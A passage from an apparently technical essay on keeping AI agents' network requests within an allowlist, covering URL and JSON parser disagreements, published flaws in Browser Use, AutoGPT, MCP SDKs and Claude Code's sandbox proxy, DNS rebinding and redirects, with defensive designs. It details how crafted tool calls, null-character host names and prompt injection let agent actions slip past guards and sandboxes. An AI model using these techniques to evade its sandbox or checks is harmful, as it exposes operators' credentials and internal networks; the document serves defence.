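Thomson and Schinazi's main remedy is to fix the software that produces the errors, but an agent's operator usually can't do that for other people's websites. The operator also isn't responsible for keeping the web compatible. If the filter refuses a link, the agent misses that page, but people can still open it in their browsers.

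A short allowlist also limits how many usable links a strict grammar rejects. The agent can't visit unlisted hosts anyway, so it loses only irregularly written links to listed hosts. The operator can run every entry through the grammar before the agent starts to find out which hosts need an exception.

Browser makers have a harder choice, because any new restriction can break sites for everyone. Blok (2021) objected that additions to the standard's list of forbidden characters had made more addresses with non-web schemes fail. In *Intent to Ship*, Guo (2023) nevertheless announced that Chrome would start rejecting spaces, angle brackets and vertical bars in hosts, to match the standard.

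The standard is still changing, and anyone who had proved two complete URL parsers equivalent would have to revisit the proof after each change. In June 2026, van Kesteren was asking for opinions on whether to relax the rules for two punctuation marks in hosts outside the web's own schemes, and answering questions about a proposed rewrite of the step that converts names to ASCII. The small grammar depends only on how parsers treat lowercase letters, digits, single hyphens and dots in a host, which is much less likely to change. A developer can recheck its five steps in a few minutes.

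LangSec researchers have become less confident that the classical language classes suit real formats. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most mathematical models of parsing are insufficient in practice, partly because many formats contain length fields, which context-free grammars can't express. This is a serious objection to LangSec in general, but URLs have no length fields.

Components can also disagree about the messages that carry a URL. An HTTP/1.1 request is not context-free, and even JSON, which is context-free, can be read in different ways. The JSON specification advises against repeating a name within an object but doesn't forbid it, and Ali and Smith report that parsers differ in which value they keep. If a tool call contained two values for the address, the filter might check one while the fetching tool used the other. The framework should refuse any tool call with a repeated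 name before it extracts the address.

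## Passing on the address that was checked

A strict grammar makes parsers agree by limiting the addresses they receive. An agent can also use a shared parse, in which the software parses the address once and uses the result for both the check and the request. Two flaws in popular agent software show the risk of parsing twice. In each case, the policy layer extracted a host, approved it and discarded it, and the component that made the request then parsed the original text again.

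### How Browser Use and AutoGPT lost track of the host

Browser Use's check parsed the address with Python's `urllib` and took the userinfo, host and port from the result as one string. To remove the port, it cut this string at a colon and kept the part before it. But userinfo can also contain a colon, and when it did, the check treated part of the userinfo as the host. The browser parsed the address correctly and went to the real host, even if the operator had not listed it. The check could have used the host name that `urllib` provides in a separate field.

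Mudryi and colleagues found the flaw while reviewing the project's source code. More than 60,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project by May 2025. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of flaws in open-source software, lists all versions up to 0.1.44 as affected and rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) rates it medium, at 4.0. A company that patches only serious flaws might have left this one unpatched if it relied on INCIBE's rating.

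Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw by checking only the actual host name, as the developer pirate explained in *fix security issue with url parsing* (2025). The change included a test that runs several deceptive addresses through the check, which still permits addresses with genuine sign-in details. A later version of Browser Use still passes the address text to a yes-or-no check before the browser navigates. The fix corrected how the check reads an address, but the browser still reads the address separately, so any address that `urllib` and the browser interpret differently could cause the same failure again.

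The published code also contained the empty-list mistake that disabled Claude Code's sandbox. If the operator's list was empty, the function approved every address.

AutoGPT is a platform for building agents that carry out workflows without supervision. Its request code used a denylist rather than an allowlist to keep agents away from internal machines, but it failed in much the same way. The check parsed the address with `urllib`, and the platform then fetched it with `requests`, a Python library that relies on a different parser, `urllib3`. NVD's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025) attributes the flaw to "hostname confusion" between the two libraries. An attacker could write an address that the check read as a public host and `requests` read as an internal one.

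OSV's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025) lists versions before 0.4.0 as affected and rates the severity 7.5, or high. The project has released other software under the AutoGPT name, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025) specifies that the version number refers to the AutoGPT platform. The severity scores are a poor guide to what these flaws can do. Both flaws let an attacker send requests to internal services, but the critical score for Browser Use is based on a high risk to confidentiality and none to integrity, while the AutoGPT score is based on the reverse. The databases also file the Browser Use flaw under a weakness concerning URL paths and the AutoGPT flaw under SSRF, so a search for MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* finds neither.

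Majdy (2024) tightened such a check on the same platform in December 2024 with *fix(backend): Add stricter URL validation for block requests*. The added code converts backslashes to slashes, supplies a missing scheme, converts the host to ASCII and tests it against a safe pattern. These steps remove many irregular forms, but they protect the request only if the platform then fetches the rewritten address rather than the original.

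### Which defenses worked for tool calls

In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested several defenses for tool calls rather than URLs. In their setting, a guard approves each call and an executor runs it. The guard corresponds to the policy layer of a domain allowlist, and the executor corresponds to the enforcement layer.

The attacks rely on choices that JSON leaves to the parser. Parsers can disagree about how to handle a repeated key, and some ignore capitalization when matching keys to the fields a tool expects.

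To measure the effect, they gave identical bytes to twelve parser configurations and compared the results. These included the standard JSON parsers of Python and Go, and two official software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. They wrote 22 calls for one small tool. Seven repeated a key exactly, eleven contained a key with different capitalization, and four contained a copy of a key with an invisible null character at the end. Developers use eleven of the twelve configurations in practice, and these eleven form 55 pairs. In 43 pairs, the two parsers found different values for the same key in at least one call. No pair disagreed about an ordinary call, so a test suite of ordinary calls would have missed the problem.

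The programming language explained little of the disagreement. Two parsers written in Go disagreed about the null character. The two MCP kits agreed on all 22 calls in one set, but differed on 21 of 22 calls with unusual numbers because one kit accepted calls that the other refused.

Such a disagreement is dangerous when the guard's decision depends on it. In a demonstration with an airline booking tool, the researchers altered a call after the model had written it. The guard approved cancelling the user's own reservation, but the executor cancelled another customer's. Only the user's reservation appeared in the log.

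They tried five defenses against an attacker who knows how each one works. One was the strict mode that some model providers offer, which forces the model's output to fit the tool's schema, or list of permitted fields and types. It can't prevent a program further along from changing the call. The researchers ran the other four through nine targeted attacks, and tested one of them, the comparison of two parsers, with two different pairs:

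| Defense | Successful attacks, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| The guard validates the call strictly against the schema | 9 |
| The guard parses once but forwards the original bytes | 9 |
| The guard compares two settings of Python's parser | 3 |
| The guard compares Python's parser with the Go parser that one executor uses | 1 |
| Shared parse | 0 |

A larger test used 7,412 crafted inputs, with a guard that kept the first copy of a repeated key and an executor that kept the last. With no defense, 361 inputs (about 5%) triggered the attacker's action, though that share depends on how the researchers generated the inputs and which parsers they paired. Strict validation reduced the number only to 352, and forwarding the original bytes after a single parse left it at 361. No attack succeeded with the shared parse, which the researchers tried with six combinations of guard and executor.

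**Strict validation** failed because the attack calls had the fields and types the schema required. The guard also validated only its own parse of the call, and the executor then parsed the call again.

Forwarding the original bytes made no difference, because the executor never receives the guard's parse, even if that parse is perfect. Browser Use and AutoGPT worked this way.

Comparing two parsers worked in some tests and not in others. The guard parses each input with both and refuses it if the results differ. But the two parsers can agree with each other and still differ from the executor. If the second parser always gets the same result as the executor, then agreement between the two parsers guarantees that the guard and the executor agree. Any other second parser catches an attack only when its result happens to differ from the first parser's.

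The results fit this explanation. Both settings of Python's parser treated a key with a null character as a separate key, but the Go executor did not, so comparing the two settings missed these attacks. The comparison caught them once it included the executor's own parser. Similarly, when the guard ignored capitalization, adding a second parser that also ignored it caught nothing. Only one attack defeated both comparisons. It targeted a guard that searched the raw text for a forbidden word, and it hid the word with an escape sequence. All the parsers decoded the sequence in the same way, so comparing them did not reveal the attack.

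If the second parser has to be the executor's, the guard may as well use that parser's result and drop the first. That is most of the way to a shared parse, which worked as follows:

1. A program parses the original bytes once. It also parses any argument that the operator has marked as containing further JSON.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in missing defaults.
3. The guard checks the resulting object.
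4. The executor runs that object. If the executor is a separate process, the guard sends it a newly written version with a seal, a code computed with a secret key that the two share. The executor verifies the seal before it parses anything.

The researchers also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. When the design didn't strip unapproved fields, 48 of the crafted inputs got through to one executor. When it didn't parse JSON inside an argument, up to 148 did. Without the seal, an attacker could insert a repeated key after the guard's check and succeed against five of six executors.

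The complete design blocked none of 1,120 benign calls. Six commercial models wrote those calls for four simple tools, so the result is only weak evidence about how the design would treat legitimate calls that look unusual.

### The MCP Go kit and its replacement parser

The obvious repair for a parser that causes a security flaw is to replace it, as the maintainers of MCP's official Go SDK did in February 2026. The SDK had used Go's standard JSON decoder, which ignores capitalization in keys, although MCP's message format requires exact names. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026) warns that a proxy or policy layer looking for the exact names could miss a message that the SDK would accept. The database rates the flaw at 7.0. Version 1.3.1 replaced the decoder with a case-sensitive library.

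The new library had a different flaw. It treated a key ending in a null character as identical to the key without it, and if a message contained both, it used the last value. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026), published three weeks after the first advisory, rates this flaw at 8.2, higher than the flaw the replacement had fixed. Version 1.4.1 adopted a corrected release of the library. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported both flaws.

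Both repairs were necessary because the kit was violating its own message format. But a policy layer in front of the kit was still a separate program with its own parser, and neither repair could make the two parsers read every message the same way. A parser that reads names exactly is still unsafe if the other component ignores capitalization. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz reported three deployed products in which the check and the action treated capitalization differently.

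A stricter parser helps more than a merely different one. Go's newer JSON decoder rejects repeated keys and matches names exactly. When the researchers also set it to refuse unknown fields, it rejected all 22 calls with repeated or disguised keys. Strictness works here for the same reason the small URL grammar does. A stricter parser still doesn't protect a guard that searches the raw text, because that guard doesn't use the parser's result.

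### How far the result carries over to URLs

The experiment was about JSON and did not measure how URL parsers read a host, so applying its results to a domain allowlist is an inference.

We can strongly infer that the defenses that failed for JSON also fail for URLs. Forwarding the original text fails whenever the receiver parses it differently, whether the text is JSON or a URL. AutoGPT, Log4j and Google's demonstration proxy are all examples with URLs. The equivalent of strict validation is to require a valid URL, but that would not have protected Browser Use, because a valid URL can contain userinfo.

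Comparing two URL parsers has the same weakness as comparing two JSON parsers. Ajmani and colleagues' eight parsers split into two groups of four on one address. A policy layer that compared two parsers from the same group would have found no disagreement on that address, even if the browser's parser belonged to the other group.

An attacker who controls only a web page may find URLs easier to exploit than JSON. None of the ten models that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested put a repeated or disguised key into the structure of its own call, but the models often copied unusual text into a string argument. When they were told to copy a settings object exactly from a document, an oddly capitalized key survived in 82 of 84 calls. A URL is also text in a string argument, so a peculiar address would probably survive too, though an agent that is only summarizing a page may copy less faithfully.

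The success of the shared parse is harder to carry over to URLs, because the tested version doesn't parse them. It would pass an address to the browser as an ordinary string, and the browser would then extract the host itself. The closest evidence comes from tests in which the researchers turned off the parsing of JSON inside arguments, and all 154 attack strings that the models had copied got through. A URL inside an argument also goes unparsed, so a shared parse has to cover the address as well as the call around it.

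URLs also differ from JSON in ways that make the design harder to build. A tool in the same program can usually accept a parsed JSON object, but most software for controlling a browser accepts an address only as text. The researchers recommend a published canonical form for JSON, but URLs have no single form that every parser is sure to read the same way, except within a restricted set like the one the small grammar accepts. Even when every component reads the same host, the request still depends on a name lookup, which has no counterpart in the experiment.

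The 43 of 55 pairs don't indicate how many URL parsers disagree, and the 1,120 benign calls don't indicate how many ordinary links a shared parse would reject.

The argument from the design itself does carry over. If the component that makes the request uses the host from the approved object, then *e*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) for every address text, including malformed ones. The implementation still has to ensure that the component uses that object, or an address that can only be read as that object.

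### Parse once, check, then act

The following pseudocode applies the design to an agent with a fetching tool and a browser:

```
approve(text, base):
    url = parse(text, base)              # the only parse of the original text
    if parsing failed                 -> refuse: not a usable address
    if url contains userinfo          -> refuse: remove the sign-in part
    if not permitted(url)             -> refuse: scheme, host or port not listed

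    address = write(url)                 # new text, built from the parts
    if strict_host(address) != url.host
                                      -> refuse: irregular address
    if parse(address, no base) != url
                                      -> refuse: address changes when rewritten
    return Approved(url, address)        # read-only

fetch(approved):                         # a tool in the same program
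    connect to approved.url.host on approved.url.port
    attach only the credentials configured for approved.url.host
    request approved.url.path with approved.url.query
    on a redirect: fetch(approve(redirect text, approved.url))

browse(approved):                        # a browser in another process
    send approved.address to the browser's driver,
        with a request number and a seal over both
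```

`permitted` is the matching function from the rule specification. `strict_host` applies the small grammar and returns the host, or nothing if the address doesn't fit. After its first line, `approve` never passes `text` to another function, which matters more than the order of the steps.

The object itself is enough for the fetching tool. `fetch` passes the host and port to the connection function as separate values, so no URL parser runs again. Many HTTP libraries offer such a lower-level function alongside the convenient one that takes a whole address, and AutoGPT's developers could have avoided the first flaw by using it. However, the developer then has to handle redirects and credentials, which the convenient function usually manages.

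With this arrangement, the allowlist holds even if the parser is wrong. Suppose a bug makes the parser extract the wrong host from an irregular address. If that host isn't on the list, the agent can't open the page. If it is, the agent visits the wrong site, which may confuse the model, but the site is still an approved one. A WHATWG parser is still the better choice, because any other will sometimes take the agent to a different page from the one a person would reach.

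A program's type system can help keep the original text out of the request code. agent_fetch's *url_check.rs*, part of an HTTP client for agents, defines a type, `ValidatedUrl`, that holds a parsed URL with its host and scheme. The function that creates it rejects addresses with embedded sign-in details. If the request function accepts only this type, the compiler rejects any code that passes it raw text. The fields of `ValidatedUrl` are public, though, so other code can create one without calling the check, or change the host without changing the URL. Private fields would prevent both. Reading the host from the URL each time would also be safer than storing a second copy.

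Python doesn't enforce types this way, so a Python project can instead keep all network code in one module and have reviewers reject code elsewhere that opens a connection.

Everything else that depends on the host should also read it from the approved object. `fetch` selects credentials by `approved.url.host`, which avoids the error that exposed the token in Google's proxy. If a person has to confirm the request, the prompt should display the rewritten address because, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, that person is relying on whichever component prepared the text on the screen. They also recommend logging what the executor receives next to what the guard approved. When the guard and executor share one parse, the two entries should always match, so any difference means some code has bypassed the design.

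### Sending the address to another process

A browser runs as a separate process and normally accepts an address as text, so it has to parse that text even if the framework has already done so. The second parse is harmless only if the text can be read in just one way. The framework should therefore build a new address from the parsed parts and send that to the browser.

An address written afresh contains only the scheme, host, port, path, query and fragment that the parser found. Editing the original text is not a substitute, because a program that replaces a few characters keeps any irregularities its author didn't think of, as happened with Google's first fix.

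The two tests after `write` catch different faults. If a faulty parser returned a host that contained a slash, the slash would end the host early in the written address, and the browser would go to a shorter name. `strict_host` would return that shorter name, so the first test, which compares it with `url.host`, would fail. The second test parses the new address and checks that every part is unchanged, so that the agent requests the page it asked for. This round trip isn't sufficient, because a parser can be consistent with its own output and still parse an address differently from the browser. The address therefore also has to satisfy a grammar whose addresses are parsed the same way under both URL standards.

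Applying the strict grammar to the new address instead of the original also reduces refusals. The parser converts capital letters in the host to lowercase and adds a missing slash after it, so the framework no longer has to send such addresses back to the model. This avoids the earlier objection to silent correction, because the framework sends the browser only the text it has just written, never the uncorrected text. If an address contains userinfo, it is still better for the framework to refuse it with a clear message than to drop the userinfo, because a site that needed those sign-in details would then fail for no visible reason.

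The component that rewrites an address must be the one that checked it. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026) describes how breaking this rule can cause a failure in Envoy AI Gateway, which forwards MCP messages between agents and tools. An earlier proxy reads the name of a tool in a message and approves it. The gateway then parses the message without regard to capitalization, takes a different tool's name from a key with altered capitalization, and writes a new message with that name in the proper field. The new message is well formed, so nothing in it would cause the receiving server to reject it. The flaw affected versions before 0.6.0, and the database rates it as moderate.

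The advisory recommends that a gateway rewrite messages only when it has to, while Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that a guard always forward a rewritten message. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different components. A gateway that only passes messages along should forward the bytes unchanged, and a component that approves a message should send exactly what it approved. In an agent with several programs between the model and the browser, only the last one to check the address should rewrite it, and any programs after that should forward the text unchanged.

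If an attacker might be able to alter the address on its way to the browser, the framework should also seal the rewritten address. A seal over the original text would show that nobody had changed it, but the browser could still read a different host from it than the allowlist check did. Browsers don't verify such seals, so the operator needs a small driver program next to the browser that checks the seal and then hands over the text without decoding or tidying it.

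A seal doesn't protect against anyone who has the key, and an attacker who records a sealed message can send it again until it expires. The driver can stop repeats by recording the request numbers it has used and rejecting any that appear again. When the framework and the browser run on one machine and communicate over a channel that no other program can write to, the operating system's permissions may be enough protection.

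The request number also ties each decision to the request it was made for. In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent two tool calls together, one to read a file and one to delete another. The guard approved the read and denied the deletion. It matched its decisions to the calls by their order, but the executor looked the calls up by identification number. When the researchers swapped, repeated or removed the numbers, the denied deletion ran in 10 of 18 trials, even though both components had parsed the arguments identically.

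A browser that pauses each request for a policy layer's decision could fail in the same way. The browser parses the address and sends the parts to the policy layer. It doesn't need a rewritten address back, because it already has the parsed one it will use. But a page can have dozens of requests waiting at once, and an approval for an image must not release a different request. The policy layer should return the request's number with its decision, and the browser should release only the request with that number, and only to the host it submitted for checking.

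Components that agree on a URL's host name can still connect to different machines if each looks up the name separately. AutoGPT's platform had this problem after its earlier flaw. Before version 0.6.1, its check looked up the host, confirmed that the result was not an internal address and returned the URL, which the platform then requested. The request library looked up the name again, and an attacker who controlled the name's DNS records could give a different answer. NVD's *CVE-2025-31490* classifies this as DNS rebinding.

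## Carrying the decision from host name to network connection

Networks deliver data to numeric addresses, so software still has to convert an approved name into an address. After the allowlist approves `docs.example.com`, the name resolver, the encryption layer and often a proxy each interpret that name again. If any of them interprets it incorrectly, the request can go somewhere the operator never approved.

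### From a name to an encrypted connection

To request `https://docs.example.com/guides/start`, a fetching tool first passes the host name to a resolver, usually part of the operating system, which looks up the matching numeric addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS). Whoever owns a domain controls the server that answers for it and can change the answer at any time. Each answer includes a time to live, the number of seconds other machines may reuse it. The answer may also be an alias that sends the resolver to another name. Large sites often use aliases to point to a content delivery network, so an allowlist shouldn't require an entry for every name in a chain of aliases.

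A DNS lookup can leak data, because a query for an unlisted name can reach that domain's own name server, and the name may contain something the agent was supposed to keep private. The allowlist check therefore has to come before the lookup.

Next, the tool chooses an address. A host name often has several, some in the older IPv4 format and some in IPv6. Many programs try more than one and keep whichever connects first. A check that looks only at the first address in the answer may miss the one the program uses.

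The tool then opens a connection to that address on port 443. It doesn't use the host name in this step. If the address belongs to an internal machine, the tool connects to that machine.

The certificate check links the connection to the host name. In TLS, the encryption layer of HTTPS, the server presents a certificate in which a trusted authority confirms that the holder of a key controls certain names. The tool checks that `docs.example.com` is one of those names, and the server proves that it holds the key. The tool sends the path, the query and any passwords only after both steps succeed.

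Certificate verification protects against many errors in the earlier steps. An internal database can't present a valid certificate for `docs.example.com`, even if a DNS answer led the tool there. But plain HTTP, which cloud metadata endpoints usually use, has no such check. Developers also sometimes turn off certificate verification to suppress an error message. And the check happens after the connection opens, so an attacker who can see how a request failed may learn which internal addresses respond.

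A proxy is another component that may read the name. With SOCKS5, a more general protocol than the tunnels browsers request for HTTPS, the client can send the proxy either a name or a numeric address. If the client looks up the name itself and sends only the address, the proxy has no name to compare with the allowlist. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the documentation for the proxy in Codex, tells users to configure SOCKS5 so that the proxy does the lookup. In April 2026, OpenAI also removed host-name endings from the default list of destinations that skip the proxy, because those endings could make a program look up internal names locally.

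### How Claude Code's proxy approved one name and connected to another

On May 20, 2026, Aonan Guan disclosed a flaw in the proxy that limits Claude Code's shell commands. The proxy's filter and the operating system's resolver treated the same host name as ending in different places.

SOCKS5 sends a host name as a length followed by that many bytes, so the name can contain any character, including a null character. The filter checked the whole name, but the operating system looked up only the part before the null character. A program in the sandbox could therefore send a name with an unlisted host before the null character and an ending that matched a wildcard entry after it. The filter would approve the name, and the operating system would connect to the unlisted host.

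Comparing whole labels would not have helped, because the name ended in the right labels. An exact entry would have blocked the name, and Guan's warning is for people who used a wildcard. The flaw is closely related to an older one, in which a null character let attackers obtain certificates that browsers accepted for other people's sites.

The program contacted the proxy directly without using a URL parser, so a strict grammar or a shared parse in the agent framework would not have stopped it. A browser that follows the WHATWG standard rejects a null character in a host, so a web page alone probably couldn't have exploited the flaw. The attacker needed to run code in the sandbox. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, explains that a prompt injection could make the agent run such code, which could then send out any data the sandbox could reach, including cloud credentials and the agent's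 GitHub token.

The fix was to reject names with characters that aren't allowed in host names. A proxy should do this before comparing a name with the allowlist, even if the framework has already checked the address. Deleting the forbidden characters would be riskier, because the filter might check the cleaned name while the resolver receives the original.

The sources differ on when the flaw ended. Guan dates it from October 20, 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, to the release of version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it added the fix to the sandbox library's public code on March 27 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan reported the flaw on April 3 and told Lyons that he doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline. By either account, the flaw lasted more than five months, versions before 2.1.88 were vulnerable, and 2.1.90 had the fix.

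Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate of an internal finding. Guan's main complaint is that the company published no advisory, vulnerability identifier or release note. "Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one," he told Lyons, because users believe they are protected. Anthropic pointed out that anyone could view the change in the public code. It had declined Guan's request for an identifier specific to Claude Code for the earlier empty-list flaw, saying the cause was in the library. Guan accepts that vendors have different policies on identifiers but considers an advisory essential.

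Anthropic's timeline supports its decision to treat the report as a duplicate, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about notice. Few operators read the commits of a library inside a product they use. Those who had run the agent with a wildcard needed to know whether to examine their logs and replace their credentials, and Guan advised them to treat the whole period as a possible leak. On May 21, seven weeks after the fix became available, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) repeated the press report and told users to update and to restrict the agent's access to sensitive data.

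### Why a second lookup leaves a gap

Even if every component agrees on where a name ends, the name can lead to different machines at different times. In DNS rebinding, an attacker uses a name that first resolves to a harmless address and later to an internal one.

Jackson, Barth and colleagues described the attack on browsers in 2009. A user opens the attacker's page, and a script on it later sends a second request to the same name. By then the first DNS answer has expired, and the new answer is the address of a machine behind the user's firewall. The browser lets the script read the reply because the name hasn't changed. The owner of a domain may give any DNS answer for it, so the attacker doesn't need to break into a DNS server.

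In agent software, the failure often occurs between the check and the request, as it did in AutoGPT. Rogers, in *A small solution to DNS rebinding in Python*, notes that the first DNS answer can be valid for zero seconds, so the request library has to look up the name again and may get an internal address. Both components read the name correctly, but the software wrongly applies an approval based on the first answer to the second.

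Rogers found the gap in AutoGPT by testing code that its developers had just changed to fix another SSRF flaw. Miggo's *CVE-2026-27127* describes a similar case in Craft CMS, a content management system. An earlier fix had added an address check, but Craft looked up the host name separately when making the request, so rebinding could bypass the check for every blocked address. The attacker needed permission to create and edit files through Craft's programming interface, and some sites may grant that permission to the public.

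The GCVE vulnerability database lists a third case, in an MCP gateway. Before version 1.0.3, one of the gateway's administrative functions rejected internal addresses but then passed the original name to an HTTP client, which looked it up again. Operators could block specific networks and have the gateway refuse requests when a lookup failed, but both settings applied only to the first lookup. To exploit this, an attacker needed an account with a particular permission, and the administrative interface had to be on.

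This pattern is easy to fall into because a developer adding protection to existing code will usually put a check before the request and leave the request unchanged.

A short list of exact hosts makes rebinding much harder, because the attacker must control the DNS records of a listed name. That could happen if a listed domain expired and someone else registered it, or if a wildcard covered names that strangers can create. If an agent may visit any public site, the attacker can use any domain, so checking the numeric address is the main defense of the internal network.

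Developers' machines are also attractive targets. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in the official TypeScript kit for MCP, whose HTTP component shipped with protection against rebinding turned off until version 1.24.0. The database rated the flaw as high severity because MCP clients often run on workstations alongside other local services, many of which the developer may never have meant to expose.

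### Connecting to the address that was checked

The remedy is to look up the name once and keep the result:

1. After the allowlist approves the name, the software looks it up. If the lookup fails or times out, it refuses the request.
2. It checks every address in the answer and refuses the request if any of them is internal.
3. It connects to one of those addresses by number, so the connection function has no name to look up.
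4. It verifies the certificate against the approved name and uses that same name in the HTTP request.
5. If the connection drops, it retries an address from the same answer or starts again from the first step.

Many HTTP libraries make the third and fourth steps awkward because they use one name for both the connection and the certificate check. Rogers' Python solution puts the numeric address in the URL, supplies the original name for the certificate check and turns off automatic redirects. The sample takes the name from the same combined string that Browser Use's check misread, so anyone copying it should use the separate host field instead, which would be safer. For a single request, the command-line tool curl has an option that fixes the address for a given name.

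The component that looks up the host name must also make the connection. If a fetching tool checks an address and then sends the name to a proxy, the proxy looks the name up again and may get a different address from the one checked. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a design for confining coding agents, avoids this by being the only component that opens connections and by ignoring any proxy configured on the system. Companies that require a proxy can't bypass it, so their proxy has to do both the lookup and the address check.

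Codex's proxy looks up each approved name, refuses the request if the lookup fails or times out, and blocks names with non-public addresses. OpenAI describes this as a best-effort check that reduces the risk of rebinding without eliminating it. Complete prevention would require connecting to the same address that was checked. Where hostile DNS is a concern, OpenAI recommends additional controls lower in the network, such as a firewall.

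*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes a stricter approach in a sandbox for code that agents run on Linux. The sandbox looks up each listed host once, at startup, and allows connections only to the resulting addresses. It can't support wildcards because it needs every name in advance. Another thread in the sandboxed program could also change the destination in memory after the check, so the supervising process copies the address once, checks the copy and connects with it. If the sandbox can't enforce a rule without such a race, it refuses the operation.

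This works well for the short commands that Wang and Zheng have in mind. The sandbox adds about five milliseconds to a command's startup time, so an agent can start a new sandbox for each command and get fresh addresses. It would work less well for a browser session that lasts for hours, because large sites change their addresses and the agent would gradually lose access. For those sessions, a fresh lookup for each new connection is more practical, provided that the software checks each address and connects to the one it checked.

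Restricting IP addresses doesn't replace the allowlist of host names. Wang and Zheng warn that a program allowed to contact one service may reach an attacker's endpoint at the same IP address. By default, their sandbox doesn't decrypt HTTPS, so it can't tell the two apart. A fetching tool that verifies the certificate against the approved host name avoids this problem, but code written by an attacker can skip the verification.

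### Which addresses to refuse

The following groups cover most internal destinations:

| Group | Ranges | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback | `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1` | Services on its own machine |
| Private | `192.168.0.0/16`, `172.16.0.0/12` and `10.0.0.0/8`, plus `fc00::/7` | The organization's internal network |
| Link-local | `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | Nearby devices and, at `169.254.169.254`, the metadata endpoint of many cloud providers |

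Other special ranges exist, so a rule that accepts only public addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Some IPv6 addresses contain an IPv4 address, which the software has to extract and check too.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking these ranges unless there is a clear operational need. It also recommends requiring a sign-in for administrative pages rather than relying on their position in the network. If an address check fails, a request that reaches the page then still needs a sign-in.

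Products differ in which resolved addresses they refuse. Claude Code's proxy originally connected to whatever address an approved name resolved to. Since version 2.1.284, it has refused names that resolve only to loopback addresses, link-local addresses or the machine's own addresses, but it still connects to private ranges. This lets a developer reach a listed intranet site, but if a wildcard covers an untrustworthy owner's domain, the owner can point a name at the company's network and the proxy will connect. Codex refuses private addresses even for listed names. To make an exception for a single destination, the user has to list the exact numeric address or `localhost`, and a wildcard doesn't count.

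Codex's default is better for an agent that visits public websites. If the agent also needs an intranet host, the operator can record the host's exact name and expected internal address. The software then blocks the connection if the name later resolves to any other internal machine. Anthropic advises including a port in any exception for a numeric address, because without one the agent can reach every service at that address.

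### Redirects need a new decision

The website chooses where a redirect leads, so approval of the original address doesn't carry over to the new one.

Lutra Security's *CodeWhale* (2026) describes a redirect flaw in the coding agent of that name. The agent's fetching tool looked up the first address and refused internal ones, but its HTTP library then followed up to five redirects without repeating the check. An attacker's public page could therefore redirect the tool to a cloud metadata endpoint. Version 0.8.22 fixed the flaw.

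An allowlist doesn't remove this danger, because a listed site may have an open redirect like those Claroty and Snyk found. On an ordinary website, an open redirect mainly helps attackers disguise links. But if an agent follows redirects without checking them, an open redirect on any listed site lets it reach any host on the internet.

The tool should therefore turn off automatic redirects in its HTTP library and treat each new address as a new request, repeating every check from parsing to the certificate. It should also limit the number of redirects, since two pages can redirect to each other forever.

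After checking the new host, the tool also has to decide what to send there. Rogers warns that cookies can leak to another site when a program handles redirects itself. Passwords and sign-in headers can leak the same way, so the tool should choose all of these again for the new host. On some redirects, the client also resends the contents of a submitted form. If such a redirect leads to a different host, the tool should stop and return the address to the agent, even if that host is on the allowlist, because the agent chose to send the data to the first site.

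A person who approved the original request never saw the address in the redirect. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* therefore follows a redirect only if the agent could have reached the new address without asking for approval. This rule will interrupt some legitimate downloads, but it prevents one approval from covering a destination that the website picks later.

A browser normally follows redirects automatically. If it uses an egress proxy, a redirect to another HTTPS host usually requires a new tunnel, so the proxy receives the new host name and can check it. A redirect to another page on the same host can use the existing tunnel, where the proxy can't check it. This is harmless if the allowlist restricts only hosts.

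### One request and its redirect, check by check

*OpenAgenet* (2026), which proposes an infrastructure for connecting agents, calls for checks before and after the lookup, before the connection and after every redirect. It also stresses that checking the text of a URL is not enough.

The table below applies this to a fetching tool that connects through an egress proxy. The allowlist contains `docs.example.com` and `files.example.net`. The agent requests the installation guide from the first host, which redirects to a file on the second. The numeric addresses stand in for public ones and come from ranges reserved for documentation. In the example log entries, `r41` identifies the request and `hop 1` means the first redirect.

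| Step | What the component compares | Result in this request | Log entry if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool parses the address | Scheme, userinfo and host with the permitted form | HTTPS, no userinfo, `docs.example.com` | `r41 hop 0 parse irregular-address` |
| Tool checks the allowlist | Host and port with the entries | Exact match, port 443 | `r41 hop 0 allowlist not-listed` |
| Proxy checks the name it receives | Characters with those allowed in host names, then name and port with the entries | Valid name, exact match | `r41 hop 0 proxy invalid-name` or `not-listed` |
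| Proxy looks up the name | Whether an answer arrives in time | `192.0.2.10` | `r41 hop 0 lookup failed` |
| Proxy checks the answer | Every address with the public ranges | Public | `r41 hop 0 address non-public` |
| Proxy connects | Destination of the connection with the checked address | Both are `192.0.2.10` | `r41 hop 0 connect address-changed` |
| Tool verifies the certificate | Names in the certificate with `docs.example.com` | Match | `r41 hop 0 certificate wrong-name` |
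| Tool receives a redirect | Number of redirects with the limit, and the new address with the permitted form | First redirect, to `files.example.net` over HTTPS | `r41 hop 1 redirect limit-reached` or `irregular-address` |
| Tool and proxy check the new name | Host and port with the entries | Exact match, port 443 | `r41 hop 1 allowlist not-listed` |
| Proxy looks up the new name and connects | Every address with the public ranges, then the destination with the checked address | `198.51.100.7`, public and unchanged | `r41 hop 1 address non-public` or `connect address-changed` |
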